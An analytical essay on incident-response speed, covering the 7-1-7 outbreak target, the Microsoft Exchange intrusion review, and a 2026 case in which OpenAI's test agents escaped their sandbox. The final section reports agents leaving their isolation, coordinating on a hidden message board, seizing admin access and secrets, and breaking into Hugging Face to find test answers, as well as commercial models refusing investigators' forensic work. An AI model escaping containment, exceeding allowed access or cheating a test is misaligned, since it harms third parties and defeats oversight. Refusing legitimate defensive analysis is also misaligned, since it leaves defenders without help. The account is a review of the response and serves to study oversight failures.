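Bochner and colleagues applied the 7-1-7 target to 41 events between 2018 and 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, a later study from Thailand, covered 1,435 events between January 2024 and June 2025.

| Part of the target | Five countries | Thailand |
|---|---|---|
| Detection within 7 days | 22 of 41 (54%) | 85% |
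| Notification within 1 day | 29 of 41 (71%) | 73% |
| Early response within 7 days | 20 of 41 (49%) | 83% |
| All three | 11 of 41 (27%) | 50% |

The median times in the five countries were 6 days to detect, 0 to notify and 8 to complete the early response, but the slowest detection took 157 days. Responders began at least one action within a day in 80% of events, so they usually had more trouble completing the early response than starting it. Six of 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fevers, the group that includes Ebola, met the whole target, but none of the 10 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases such as measles and polio did.

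The Thai researchers counted every event that met the national criteria, while the five countries chose serious events that represented their main risks and had enough data, so Thailand's higher figures do not show that its health system is twice as good. Thailand's overall result is close to the 52% expected if failures at the three stages were unrelated (85% × 73% × 83%). If they are unrelated, fixing one stage will do little for the others. Events in hotels made up 3% of the Thai total, and none met the full target.

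Researchers have also studied the target in Liberia and Cambodia. The Cambodian study, *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics*, says the seven actions are valuable because they turn the vague idea of a rapid response into tasks a reviewer can check.

### Finding the bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a condition that delayed an action. In the five-country study, officials reconstructed each event from its records, then met for a one-day workshop to agree on what had slowed them down. They also recorded what had helped. The researchers sorted the 129 bottlenecks by type and by the level of the health system where they occurred.

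The most common bottleneck in detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease (12 of 41 bottlenecks). In notification, it was a failure to pass the report on (7 of 32). In the response, it was a lack of money or other resources to start quickly (9 of 56), followed by slow laboratory results and shortages of items such as vaccines and protective equipment. Most detection problems arose in clinics and communities, while delays in notification and response were most common in district, state and provincial offices.

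Each kind of bottleneck has its own remedy. Bochner and colleagues cite Nigeria, where a fund for investigating outbreaks cut the median time to respond from six days to two.

None of the list's 26 categories covers a senior official who received a clear warning and decided not to act, although the Ebola panels thought decisions at the top mattered a great deal. This may not have happened in any of the 41 events. But the officials responsible for detection and response named the bottlenecks themselves, and it is easier to report a missing laboratory than one's own bad judgement or a minister's.

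### Problems with a fixed target

Fixed definitions let reviewers compare outbreaks and see whether a country is improving. A target set before the outbreak also gives them a standard that does not depend on how many people died. The main weakness is that the starting date can shift. For a new disease, investigators have to work backwards to find the first patient, and finding an earlier one lengthens the time to detection. A country that investigates thoroughly can therefore look slower than one that stops early. For diseases that are always present, a higher threshold makes the starting date later.

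Officials can also make the numbers look better without lying. They might count a single visit as the start of work with a community, or choose events with flattering records. The five-country study had no outside check on the dates, and its authors acknowledge that self-assessment may have biased the results. The authors left out events without complete dates for emergence, detection and notification. If the date of a response action was missing, they used the latest date they had, which could hide a much later action. Three of them had helped to write the 2021 proposal, so they had a stake in showing that the target worked.

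Speed is a poor guide to whether an action was right. The official list specifies "appropriate" measures, but the study measured only dates. Early public messages about Ebola stressed that there was no treatment, and the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel found that this made communities less willing to cooperate. A health ministry that issued such a message on the first day would have met the part of the target that covers public messages. The researchers had also not yet tested whether faster responses by this measure led to fewer illnesses or deaths, or whether two reviewers would assign the same dates to the same event.

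*7-1-7* (Mayigane, Vedrasco and Chungong, 2023) presents the target as a complement to WHO's fuller reviews during and after an emergency. That seems right, since measuring against the target can help reviewers find a delay, but they still need interviews and records to judge the decisions behind it.

### Use outside public health

Other fields could adopt the separate clocks, the written definitions and the search for bottlenecks at each stage. They could agree before an incident on a list of early actions, so that responders do not choose afterwards which ones count. A company expecting computer intrusions might list preserving the logs, cutting off the intruder's access and warning affected customers. Some starting dates would be easier to find than in medicine, because a log may record the minute the intruder first entered.

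The numbers 7, 1 and 7 would not suit other kinds of incident. If cases of a disease double every three weeks, they grow by about a quarter in one week, which a health service can often handle. An intruder can copy a database in an afternoon, and at Fukushima a few hours without cooling could ruin a reactor. Early delay is also especially harmful with a contagious disease, because each patient can infect others. If a chemical leaks at a steady rate, the tenth day of delay does about as much damage as the first.

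## The Microsoft Exchange Online intrusion and the Cyber Safety Review Board

Computer logs can date the start of an incident to the minute, but only if someone has kept them. In 2023, hackers read the email of senior American officials on a service run by Microsoft. The State Department used detailed logs to detect the intrusion, but few if any of the other victims had such logs. Microsoft had no logs showing how the hackers had obtained the key that let them in. A US government panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board, reviewed the case for seven months and criticised Microsoft for letting the intrusion happen, failing to notice it, and leaving a false explanation uncorrected for half a year.

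Investigators link the hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, to the Chinese government. When someone logs in, Microsoft issues a token, a digital pass that its services accept. A secret signing key marks each token as genuine, so anyone who has the key can forge tokens. The hackers had a key from 2016 that Microsoft had meant to retire in March 2021. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the hackers use it to get into business and government mailboxes too.

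The hackers got into the email of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and the hackers stole about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. These figures and most of the dates below come from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

| Date | Event |
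|---|---|
| 15 May 2023 | Earliest known access to victims' email |
| 15–16 June | The State Department detects the intrusion and contacts Microsoft |
| 24 June | Microsoft disables the stolen key |
| 26 June | Microsoft discovers that the hackers are forging tokens |
| 11 July | Microsoft announces the intrusion |
| 6 September | Microsoft explains how it lost the key |
| November | Microsoft tells the Board that the explanation was inaccurate |
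| 12 March 2024 | Microsoft corrects it in public |
| 20 March | Date of the Board's report |

### From detection to containment

State Department analysts noticed unusual access to mailboxes on 15 June. The next day, an alarm rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", produced several alerts. The rule had given false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

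Microsoft needed ten more days to understand what was happening. Its staff first assumed the hackers had stolen passwords or broken into victims' devices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices on Microsoft's early advice, but the work turned out to be useless. The hackers got into six more State Department accounts between 21 and 24 June. Microsoft discovered the forged tokens on 26 June, investigated overnight, and gave the incident its highest level of urgency the next day.

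The Board's dates are hard to reconcile. According to the main timeline in its report, Microsoft disabled the key on 24 June, two days before it understood that the hackers were using it. According to another part of the report, Microsoft identified the method of attack by 27 June and then quickly cancelled everything derived from the key. Either way, Microsoft acted fast once it understood the problem. The containment seems to have worked, because the hackers almost immediately turned to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes.

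The Board did not judge whether ten days was too long. It gave seven reasons for calling Microsoft's security culture inadequate, and none concerned the speed of containment. The delay may have been reasonable, since stolen passwords and infected devices were the usual explanations for such intrusions. To judge that, a reviewer would need to know when Microsoft first checked which key had signed the suspicious tokens, and how difficult that check was.

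### The logs that customers had to buy

The State Department's alarm used a log of access to individual mailboxes. Microsoft supplied this log only to customers with a premium licence. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks, later simulated the intrusion and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving traces in the log. Other victims would therefore have had evidence of the intrusion if they had bought the same licence.

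The Commerce Department did not have the extra logging before the intrusion. Microsoft told the department on 23 June that hackers had taken data two days earlier, but later records showed that the hackers had first got in on 6 June. Microsoft switched on the extra logging, but it could not recover records it had never collected, so Commerce's staff never had enough data for a complete assessment of the damage.

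A reviewer can hardly blame those staff for failing to search records that did not exist. Commerce's earlier decision not to buy the licence is harder to judge, because the answer depends on the price and on whether anyone would have read the log. The Board heard that few organisations analysed the log in detail and that smaller ones would struggle to do so. The State Department had built its alarms from three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access.

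The Board put most of the responsibility on cloud providers. It recommended that they record all access to customers' business data, keep the records for at least six months and give them to customers at no extra charge. That seems fair, since customers can't easily judge the value of records whose main use may be to reveal a fault in the provider's own system. But many customers would still need help using them.

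Microsoft also lacked logs that could show how the key was stolen, which it attributed to its retention policies. This excuses the investigators who searched in 2023, but not the managers who set the policies. The Board wanted providers to keep such records while a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. For this key, Microsoft would have had to keep records from 2016 onwards, and the Board did not estimate the cost.

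### Warnings that looked like spam

Microsoft began notifying organisations around 19 June and individuals around 4 July. It used emails, text messages and pop-up messages, which some people mistook for spam and ignored. Congressman Don Bacon received an email telling him to change his password and thought it might be fraudulent, so he changed the password without using the email's instructions. He did not learn that hackers had been in his account until the FBI contacted him a month later.

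The FBI obtained a list of American victims from Microsoft on 10 July. After finding that some did not know about the intrusion, it arranged to notify every account owner it could identify. Legal limits on what Microsoft could tell the government kept agencies from immediately learning which of their employees had had personal email stolen. Microsoft also named the Commerce Department as a victim in its public announcement without warning the department first.

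A review that considers only when a company sent its notices would miss most of these problems. The Board recommended that providers check whether victims have received a warning and tell them how to protect themselves. It also proposed an easily recognised mobile phone alert for the most serious cases.

### How the Board worked

President Biden required the creation of the Board in an executive order of May 2021, and the homeland security secretary set it up using an existing power to form advisory committees. Its founders loosely modelled it on the NTSB. The Department of Homeland Security's *Cyber Safety Review Board Charter* (2023) allowed it to assess the weaknesses behind an incident and how organisations and government agencies had responded, but it could only give advice. Its $3.2 million budget included the cost of seven staff.

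CISA's director appointed up to 20 board members from government and industry. The chair had to be a federal official and the deputy chair had to be from the private sector. Private-sector members served unpaid and in a personal capacity, and had to disclose their finances. Members with a conflict of interest had to recuse themselves. Four did so in the Microsoft case and twelve took part, according to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024).

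The Board could not issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce evidence. It relied on briefings and written answers from 20 organisations, including Microsoft, several of its competitors, the State and Commerce departments, and the British cyber agency. Microsoft began giving evidence in November 2023, and the Board's leaders believed it had answered their questions as well as it could. Many of the report's footnotes contain only the word "Anonymized", so outsiders can't check the sources behind them.

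### The comparison with other cloud providers

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It supported this partly by asking other large cloud providers how they protected their own keys and tokens, so the conclusion did not rest on hindsight alone.

Google had rebuilt much of its identity system after a 2009 hack that researchers have linked to the same group. It now records many of the tokens it issues, so that it can recognise forgeries, and replaces keys automatically where possible. Amazon's system signs each request so that it authorises only one specific action. Oracle requires each customer to have a separate pair of keys, whereas Microsoft had a single consumer key that could give access to almost any mailbox on the service.

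Like the comparison with Fukushima Daini, this partly guards against hindsight, but it has two weaknesses. Each provider supplied the information about itself, and all of them compete with Microsoft. The Board also drew its list of good practices from the whole industry, stating that at least one major provider used each practice. This shows that the practices were feasible, but not that every competitor used them all.

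The comparison also covered only prevention and detection, not response. The Board did not report how quickly Google or Amazon had contained a similar intrusion, or how promptly they had corrected their own public mistakes.

Some of the best evidence against Microsoft concerned its own handling of consumer signing keys and did not depend on competitors. Microsoft used to replace these keys by hand, but it stopped altogether in 2021 after the process was linked to a major outage. This left it more exposed to the next incident. A short pause would have been proportionate, but by 2023 Microsoft had still not finished an automatic replacement process, and it had no system for alerting staff when an old key was still active.

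Another of the Board's seven reasons is less convincing. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that hackers linked to Russian intelligence had broken into its corporate email. The Board counted this against the company's security culture without having investigated it. A later intrusion may suggest that reforms were slow, but it cannot show that particular decisions in 2021 or 2023 were unreasonable.

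### A correction six months late

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition*, published on 6 September 2023, traced the loss of the key to a computer crash in April 2021. According to Microsoft, the crash produced a "crash dump", a snapshot of the failed program, which wrongly included the key. Staff moved the dump to a less protected network, and the hackers later broke into the account of an engineer who had access to the dump. Microsoft acknowledged that it had no logs of the theft and called this the "most probable" route. But it presented the key's presence in the dump as an established fact and declared the technical investigation finished.

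Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key. It realised soon after publishing the post that it was wrong, and told the Board so in November, but left it unchanged. It argued that the errors were "not material". When the Board asked in writing about a correction, Microsoft replied that explaining its deliberations would reveal legally privileged information. It published the correction on 12 March 2024, 188 days after the original post and eight days before the date of the Board's report.

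Outsiders had meanwhile relied on Microsoft's account. TechTarget's *How Storm 0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* repeated the crash-dump explanation as fact and was updated only after the correction. *Storm-0558 Update*, from the cloud security company Wiz, praised Microsoft's openness but found that Microsoft's post raised as many questions as it answered.

The government committee on Fukushima criticised officials for misleading the public during the emergency. The Cyber Safety Review Board applied a similar standard to the months after containment. It listed the late correction as one of its seven reasons, separately from the errors that let the hackers in, and recommended that all cloud providers promptly correct significant mistakes in their public statements.

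The Board reasoned that customers use these statements to judge their own risk. A company that doesn't know how it lost a key can't be sure it has closed the gap. The September post listed four improvements, three of which dealt with crash dumps or with finding keys on the network where the dump had supposedly gone. If the hackers had obtained the key some other way, those three might have done nothing to stop them from doing it again.

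A late correction is easier to judge fairly than most decisions in an incident, because the reviewer does not have to estimate what the company should have foreseen. Microsoft knew that its statement was wrong. Reviewers should measure the delay from when the company learned of the mistake, since companies that fear blame for every early error will publish less. The Board established only that Microsoft learned of it "soon after" publication, but even measured from the November interview, the delay was about four months.

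Microsoft could have withdrawn its old explanation without offering a new one, by stating in a single sentence that nobody had found the crash dump. It could argue that its investigation was still going on, that the number of victims had not changed, and that a second hasty explanation might also have been wrong, but none of this justified leaving the old one in place. Even the March update was grudging. Microsoft kept as its "leading hypothesis" that the key had got out through operational errors and that the hackers had reached it through the engineer's account. The Board noted that the company had not fully abandoned the crash-dump theory as a likely cause.

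### Microsoft's reply

In written testimony submitted before a congressional hearing in June 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the Board's report "without equivocation or hesitation" (Smith, 2024). Government Technology reported his view that Microsoft's "biggest mistake" had been to let other employees leave security to its specialists.

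Microsoft also made security part of its employees' performance reviews (Microsoft, 2024). Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) credits the Board with prompting that instruction. The Board does not deserve all the credit for the reforms, because Microsoft had announced its main programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, before the Board's report. A few days after the report came out, Rob Joyce, who served on the Board, saw "significant effort" by the company (*Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce, 2024), but it was too early to tell whether the effort had made customers safer.

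### Whether the Board was independent

The six parts of independence give a mixed picture.

| Part | The Board's arrangements |
|---|---|
| Appointment | CISA's director chose the members, and the homeland security secretary could close the Board |
| Payment | Members received no pay for the work, and CISA funded the staff |
| Scope | The president, the secretary or CISA's director decided what to review |
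| Access | Companies cooperated voluntarily |
| Analysis | Members voted on the report, and any who disagreed could attach their own |
| Publication | The report went unaltered to the president, who could keep it private |

Industry members were the most obvious concern. According to MeriTalk, Congressman Andrew Garbarino argued that companies could seek favour with CISA's director to win a seat and then investigate their competitors. The public could not see how CISA chose members or decided on recusals. Garbarino also thought companies would be reluctant to give sensitive information to a panel of rivals.

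The danger was real, but less serious in the Microsoft case than he suggested. Only four of the twelve reviewers came from outside government, and none of them worked for a major cloud competitor. At the time, they worked for a bank, a think tank, a nonprofit and the telecoms company Verizon. Recusal can also deprive the Board of expertise, because the people with conflicts are often those who know most about the technology. Greene suggested letting the Board add temporary voting members with the right expertise.

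The eight federal officials had a different conflict. Their agencies depended on Microsoft and might have hesitated to damage it, but they also had a motive to blame Microsoft rather than the government that had approved and bought its services. The report was so harsh on Microsoft that any reluctance to damage the company evidently did not prevail. The motive to protect the government may have had some influence. The Board found that government security rules did not consistently require good handling of keys, but it treated this briefly and held no agency responsible. In Senate testimony, Herr (2024) called for a design that protected the Board from the interests of both industry and government.

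The Board's reliance on voluntary cooperation limited what it could publish as well as what it could learn. Under its charter, the Board could include non-public information in a public report only with written consent from whoever controlled that information. Microsoft apparently had to consent before the Board could publish the company's admission about the September post. A less cooperative company could have refused, or declined to meet the Board at all. The Biden administration asked Congress to give the Board a limited subpoena power that only its federal members could vote to use. Greene supported some power of this kind, arguing that companies would cooperate more readily if they knew it existed.

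Officials also decided which incidents the Board would not review. Biden had ordered it to begin with SolarWinds, an attack in which Russian hackers used a company's software updates to enter government networks. The Board never reviewed that attack, and experts told ProPublica that the reasons were unclear. CISA said that a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, had become more urgent by early 2022. That may explain the first review, but not why the Board chose a criminal hacking group for its second. ProPublica thought a full account of SolarWinds would have been devastating to Microsoft, which had long known about a weakness that the hackers used. Nobody has shown that officials avoided the case for this reason, but they could have removed much of the suspicion by publishing a proper explanation at the time.

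Greene, who led the drafting of the executive order and later joined the Board, regretted placing the Board so close to CISA. In late 2024 CISA was helping telecoms companies respond to another Chinese intrusion, Salt Typhoon, while the Board was starting to review it. Companies feared that whatever they told CISA's responders would reach the Board, and some were more willing to talk to the FBI or the intelligence agencies. Greene recommended waiting until an incident was over before reviewing it. Waiting would protect the response, but an intrusion can last for years, and in the meantime records may be lost and memories may fade.

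### The dismissal of the members

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the acting homeland security secretary ended the terms of everyone on the department's advisory committees. The stated aim was "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) reported that the order removed the Board's non-government members. The Board had not finished investigating Salt Typhoon, and a letter published by the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2025) warned that the removals had significantly affected that investigation.

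The order showed that a new administration could stop a review halfway through. It covered every advisory committee in the department, so it is not evidence that anyone wanted to suppress the Salt Typhoon findings. *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a post by someone who had worked with two of the department's other committees, predicted that the dismissals would produce committees that told the department what it wanted to hear.

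As a remedy, Greene proposed moving the Board's staff to the Office of the National Cyber Director. This would separate them from CISA but leave them open to influence from the White House. That office had no director by November 2026 (Rosenzweig, 2026, *Quo iisti CSRB?*). Protecting members from dismissal would probably require a law that gave them fixed terms and limited the grounds for removing them.

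The executive order was still in force in September 2025, but the Board remained empty in November 2026. That month Microsoft's email service, the FAA, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency all had serious failures within six days. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reported that officials had not tied any of the failures to hackers and that the organisations were largely investigating themselves. Two members of Congress introduced a bill for a new cyber and AI investigations board on 18 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

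The case against restoring the old Board is that it had too little protection from politics and commercial rivalry, and could discourage companies from asking the government for help. Greene thought the Board's second review gained nothing from the government's involvement, because the private sector already knew the hackers well.

The Microsoft review is the best argument for the Board. The Board could question a company, its customers and its competitors, and compare their answers with what the intelligence agencies knew. No customer or security firm had that access, and a company reviewing itself would have had little reason to publish the comparison. Without the Board's repeated questions, Microsoft might have left its September explanation in place for much longer.

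## OpenAI and Hugging Face: how quickly OpenAI acted on its warnings

The Cyber Safety Review Board had no members in July 2026. That month, AI agents in an OpenAI security test left their sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

The fullest account of OpenAI's response is therefore its own. OpenAI ran the test, ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software, with some safeguards switched off to find the upper limit of what its models could do. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August, and times are in UTC.

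| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board and going online without permission | The observation does not reach the leaders who handle the July incident |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags scanning of the research network | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software service | Takes the service offline and rebuilds it |
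| 7 July | | Resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | Nothing, because no alert follows |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | Contacts Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July, 12:03 | The monitoring tool flags unusual account activity | Investigates |
| 19 July, 17:37 | | Begins stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Evidence links OpenAI's agents to the break-in | Tells Hugging Face, blocks the test and cuts network access |
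| 21 July | | Discloses its involvement |
| 23 July | | Staff report that all work with the family of research models has stopped |
| 25 July | | Stops all training and use of the main model involved and its derivatives |
| 29 July | Staff find another version from the same family | Shuts it down |

The intervals vary from hours to weeks.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May observation | 27 June alert | About a month |
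| 27 June alert | 5 July incident | 8 days |
| Opening of the 5 July incident | Rebuilt service online | 5 hours 26 minutes |
| Renewed internet access | First confirmed leak from Hugging Face | 3 days 5 hours |
| Renewed internet access | 19 July alert | 11 days 12 hours |
| 19 July alert | First steps to stop the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Hugging Face's disclosure | OpenAI's attribution | 4 days |
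| Attribution | Public disclosure | 1 day |
| Attribution | Shutdown of the last version found | 9 days |

All three of OpenAI's alerts fell on a weekend. The last came at about five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where the company is based. A reviewer would want to know how many people were on shift each time and how senior they were.

### What the agents gained on 19 July

Agents made a lot of progress in the 5 hours and 34 minutes between the last alert and the first steps to stop them. By 14:43 they had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. By 15:59 they had full control of a machine outside their sandbox, and at 16:48 they created an administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs, agents solved a challenge that was part of the test.

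Five and a half hours isn't obviously too long to investigate an ambiguous alert. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face, and Microsoft had needed ten days to understand the 2023 intrusion. But OpenAI's responders had dealt with a takeover of the same software service two weeks earlier, so they had reason to fear another. Pausing the test while they investigated would have caused little disruption, and doing so within two and a half hours would probably have prevented the theft of the secrets.

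### Continuing the test on 27 June

The on-call staff traced the June alert to agents that, in OpenAI's description, were using the software service as a message board and a route into other parts of the network. OpenAI wrote that description two months later, so it is unclear how much the staff understood on the day. They apparently did not know that another team had seen similar behaviour in late May, including unauthorised internet access. Agents had gained administrator access to the service on the evening of 26 June, but responders discovered this only on 5 July.

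An agent's task in ExploitGym is to attack software, so a tool that looks for hostile activity will naturally react to it. If tests like this often set off the tool, a rule of stopping at every alert would make them almost impossible to run. The activity staff had seen was also inside OpenAI's own network.

However, OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, inside their sandboxes, on their assigned targets. Agents that scan the wider network and leave messages for one another have got around their isolation, whatever the test is about. The staff could have cut ExploitGym off from the software service, replaced the agents' shared login, asked other teams whether they had seen anything similar, or passed the decision to someone more senior. OpenAI replaced the shared login only after the incident of 5 July. Its account of 27 June mentions no step short of stopping the run.

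The advice not to stop may have been reasonable from people who had not heard about the May observation, which the company had failed to pass on to them. Taking no other action is harder to defend.

Stopping that run might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI was training the model mainly responsible for the break-in during the weeks when agents could use the message board and get online, so the model may already have learned to look for such routes. In terms of the proportionality test, stopping one run would have prevented only part of the expected harm, while a wider investigation begun that weekend could have prevented much more.

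### Resuming on 7 July

By the evening of 5 July, responders knew that agents had used the software service so heavily that it had failed. They had also found an unauthorised account on the service and additions that let agents run commands. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and had a new version running within hours. OpenAI told the service's developer about the flaw on 6 July. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

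Security teams normally fix a vulnerability and then restore the service. The tests also served a safety purpose, since OpenAI uses them to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, which would have mildly reassured anyone who noticed.

But OpenAI had repaired the flaw without dealing with the agents' ability and willingness to find another. Even the software's developer hadn't known about the flaw, so OpenAI had just learned that its agents could discover unknown flaws and would use them against its own systems. It then gave agents the same test, with the same software between them and the internet. OpenAI could have seen that this was dangerous without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face.

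According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board. The team that had seen it in May knew, and the on-call staff of 27 June may have known too. The leaders could probably have found it themselves, because OpenAI had preserved the old service's storage, where agents had been leaving messages. Those messages included advice on getting around the network restrictions.

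OpenAI had several options short of cancelling the tests:

- wait a few more days and read the preserved files
- restart the less dangerous tests first
- run ExploitGym without the software service, which OpenAI removed from the research environment altogether after 20 July
- monitor the agents' written reasoning, as it already did for many training runs and most internal coding work
- give the agents the standing instructions it uses in its products, which tell them to stay within bounds

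OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's usual product set-up can make agents over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI measured this only after the incident, so on 7 July responders could not have known the size of the effect. They did know that the test lacked the protections used in OpenAI's products.

Some of OpenAI's other findings should not count against the responders. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The case for removing them is easier to make in hindsight, although agents had first turned to the software service in May, when they were stuck on tasks they could not complete.

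This was the least defensible of OpenAI's three decisions. The responders had good evidence that the isolation was inadequate, and a longer pause would only have delayed some tests. The technical report does not identify who approved the restart.

### Widening the shutdown after 20 July

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym for all models. It also initially blocked all outbound network access from the environment where its agents ran. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. OpenAI did not finish shutting down the models until 29 July, and it later paused some training of its newest models.

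By then responders knew that their agents had probably broken into another company, but not how many other organisations the agents had reached. Restricting the network first made sense because more than one model was involved. Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different research model and had regained administrator access with material earlier agents had left behind. With no way out of the network, the models could do less harm while staff found where each one was running.

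There is little reason to think OpenAI went too far by stopping derivative models that had not attacked anybody. OpenAI used the main model only for internal research, few employees worked with it, and stopping those models did not affect service to its customers.

The delay is harder to understand because stopping had few drawbacks. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model five days after the attribution. The unauthorised internet access in May had happened during training, not in ExploitGym, so OpenAI had reason to think that blocking one test would not be enough. It could have taken away the model's tools on 20 July and let researchers continue with work that needed only text. The extra version found on 29 July suggests that OpenAI lacked a complete list of where related models were running, which a company can prepare before an incident.

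Overall, the breadth of the shutdown was proportionate. OpenAI was slow to stop the main model, but the network restrictions made that delay less dangerous than the 7 July restart.

### Where OpenAI lost the most time

The main delay was in recognising the problem. People at OpenAI saw signs of it in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but nobody with authority connected them. Agents first reached the internet through the software service on 26 May, and did so again 43 days later, after the rebuild.

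OpenAI then received no alerts for eleven and a half days, from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July to the activity flagged on 19 July. It therefore missed the entire attack on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's disclosure gave OpenAI another chance to recognise what had happened. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July, but only to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face later told OpenAI that the name of one of its servers had come up in the investigation. If Hugging Face had already noticed the name by 17 July, the two companies might have linked the incidents three days earlier by talking in more detail.

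The link emerged partly by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk OpenAI gave at Black Hat, a security conference. OpenAI found stolen credentials during its own investigation and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, then learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them.

There is less evidence about who had the authority to stop a run, including whether the on-call staff had it on 27 June. The rules were probably unclear, since OpenAI has now promised clearer ones on who can stop a run or approve a restart. It is also building faster ways to halt tests, and the lack of them may explain part of the delay on 19 July.

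### OpenAI's verdict on its own response

On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report and a shorter post, in which it judged its response slightly differently. In the report, OpenAI conceded that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the post, it wrote that they "should have", and added that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident. The evidence better supports "should have", which implies that OpenAI was at fault, not only that it could have responded faster.

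Both versions include the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight". The phrase is fair for the ambiguous alert of 27 June but less fair for the May observation, because the team knew at the time that an agent had gone online without permission.

OpenAI's public statements became more complete over the summer. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the activity but left out the 27 June alert and the 5 July incident. It also described one of the models as "pre-release". A week later it clarified that the model was a research prototype never meant for the public, whereas Microsoft had taken six months to make its correction. OpenAI described the July outage at Black Hat in early August, but the 27 June alert does not appear in Willison's timeline of that talk.

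OpenAI says that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitoring examines agents' actions and written reasoning for signs of cheating, deception or attempts to get around safeguards. The claim is plausible, since many agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had already studied this incident in detail, so the claim is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch a new one.

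OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. Monitors improved in this way will do well on the same incident, so a fairer test would use incidents that the designers had never seen, mixed with ordinary runs.

OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate for the claim. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in 10,000, a million runs would produce 100 false alarms, and staff might start to treat a real alarm as routine. OpenAI's investigation covered millions of runs, so even a small error rate matters.

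A page also helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's staff received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and the tests continued both times. The promised warning might not have come very early, either. The first confirmed leak from Hugging Face was at 04:38 on 11 July, and a page 24 hours before that would have come more than two days after the agents had regained internet access. OpenAI said "more than a day", however, so the page could have come earlier.

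### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face could not identify the intruder in its systems. The attack lasted 57 hours and 36 minutes, from the first confirmed leak to the last recorded action at 14:14 on 13 July. It ended after Hugging Face's staff cut off network access.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from the company's forensic timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions. The timeline begins on 9 July because it includes the agents' preparations on other companies' systems. It is unusually detailed because Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs while trying to stop the agents.

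Hugging Face also had trouble recognising warnings. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several of its security systems produced signals during the attack, but the company did not connect them or raise their priority as it should have. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that each early probe fell below the threshold for escalation. Yet Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to an AI-assisted system that connected such signals. Both accounts can be true if the system made the connection late in the attack.

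Weekend staffing may have contributed, since about 44% of the recorded actions took place on Saturday 11 July. Afterwards, Hugging Face improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The attack was hard to contain. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agents rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path. Hugging Face closed the original entry points, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. The precaution was sensible because, according to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. If the company had replaced only those, the rest might have remained usable.

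Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that they could run on their own machines, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. A reviewer should not blame the staff for failing to foresee the refusals, but other companies can now prepare for similar ones.

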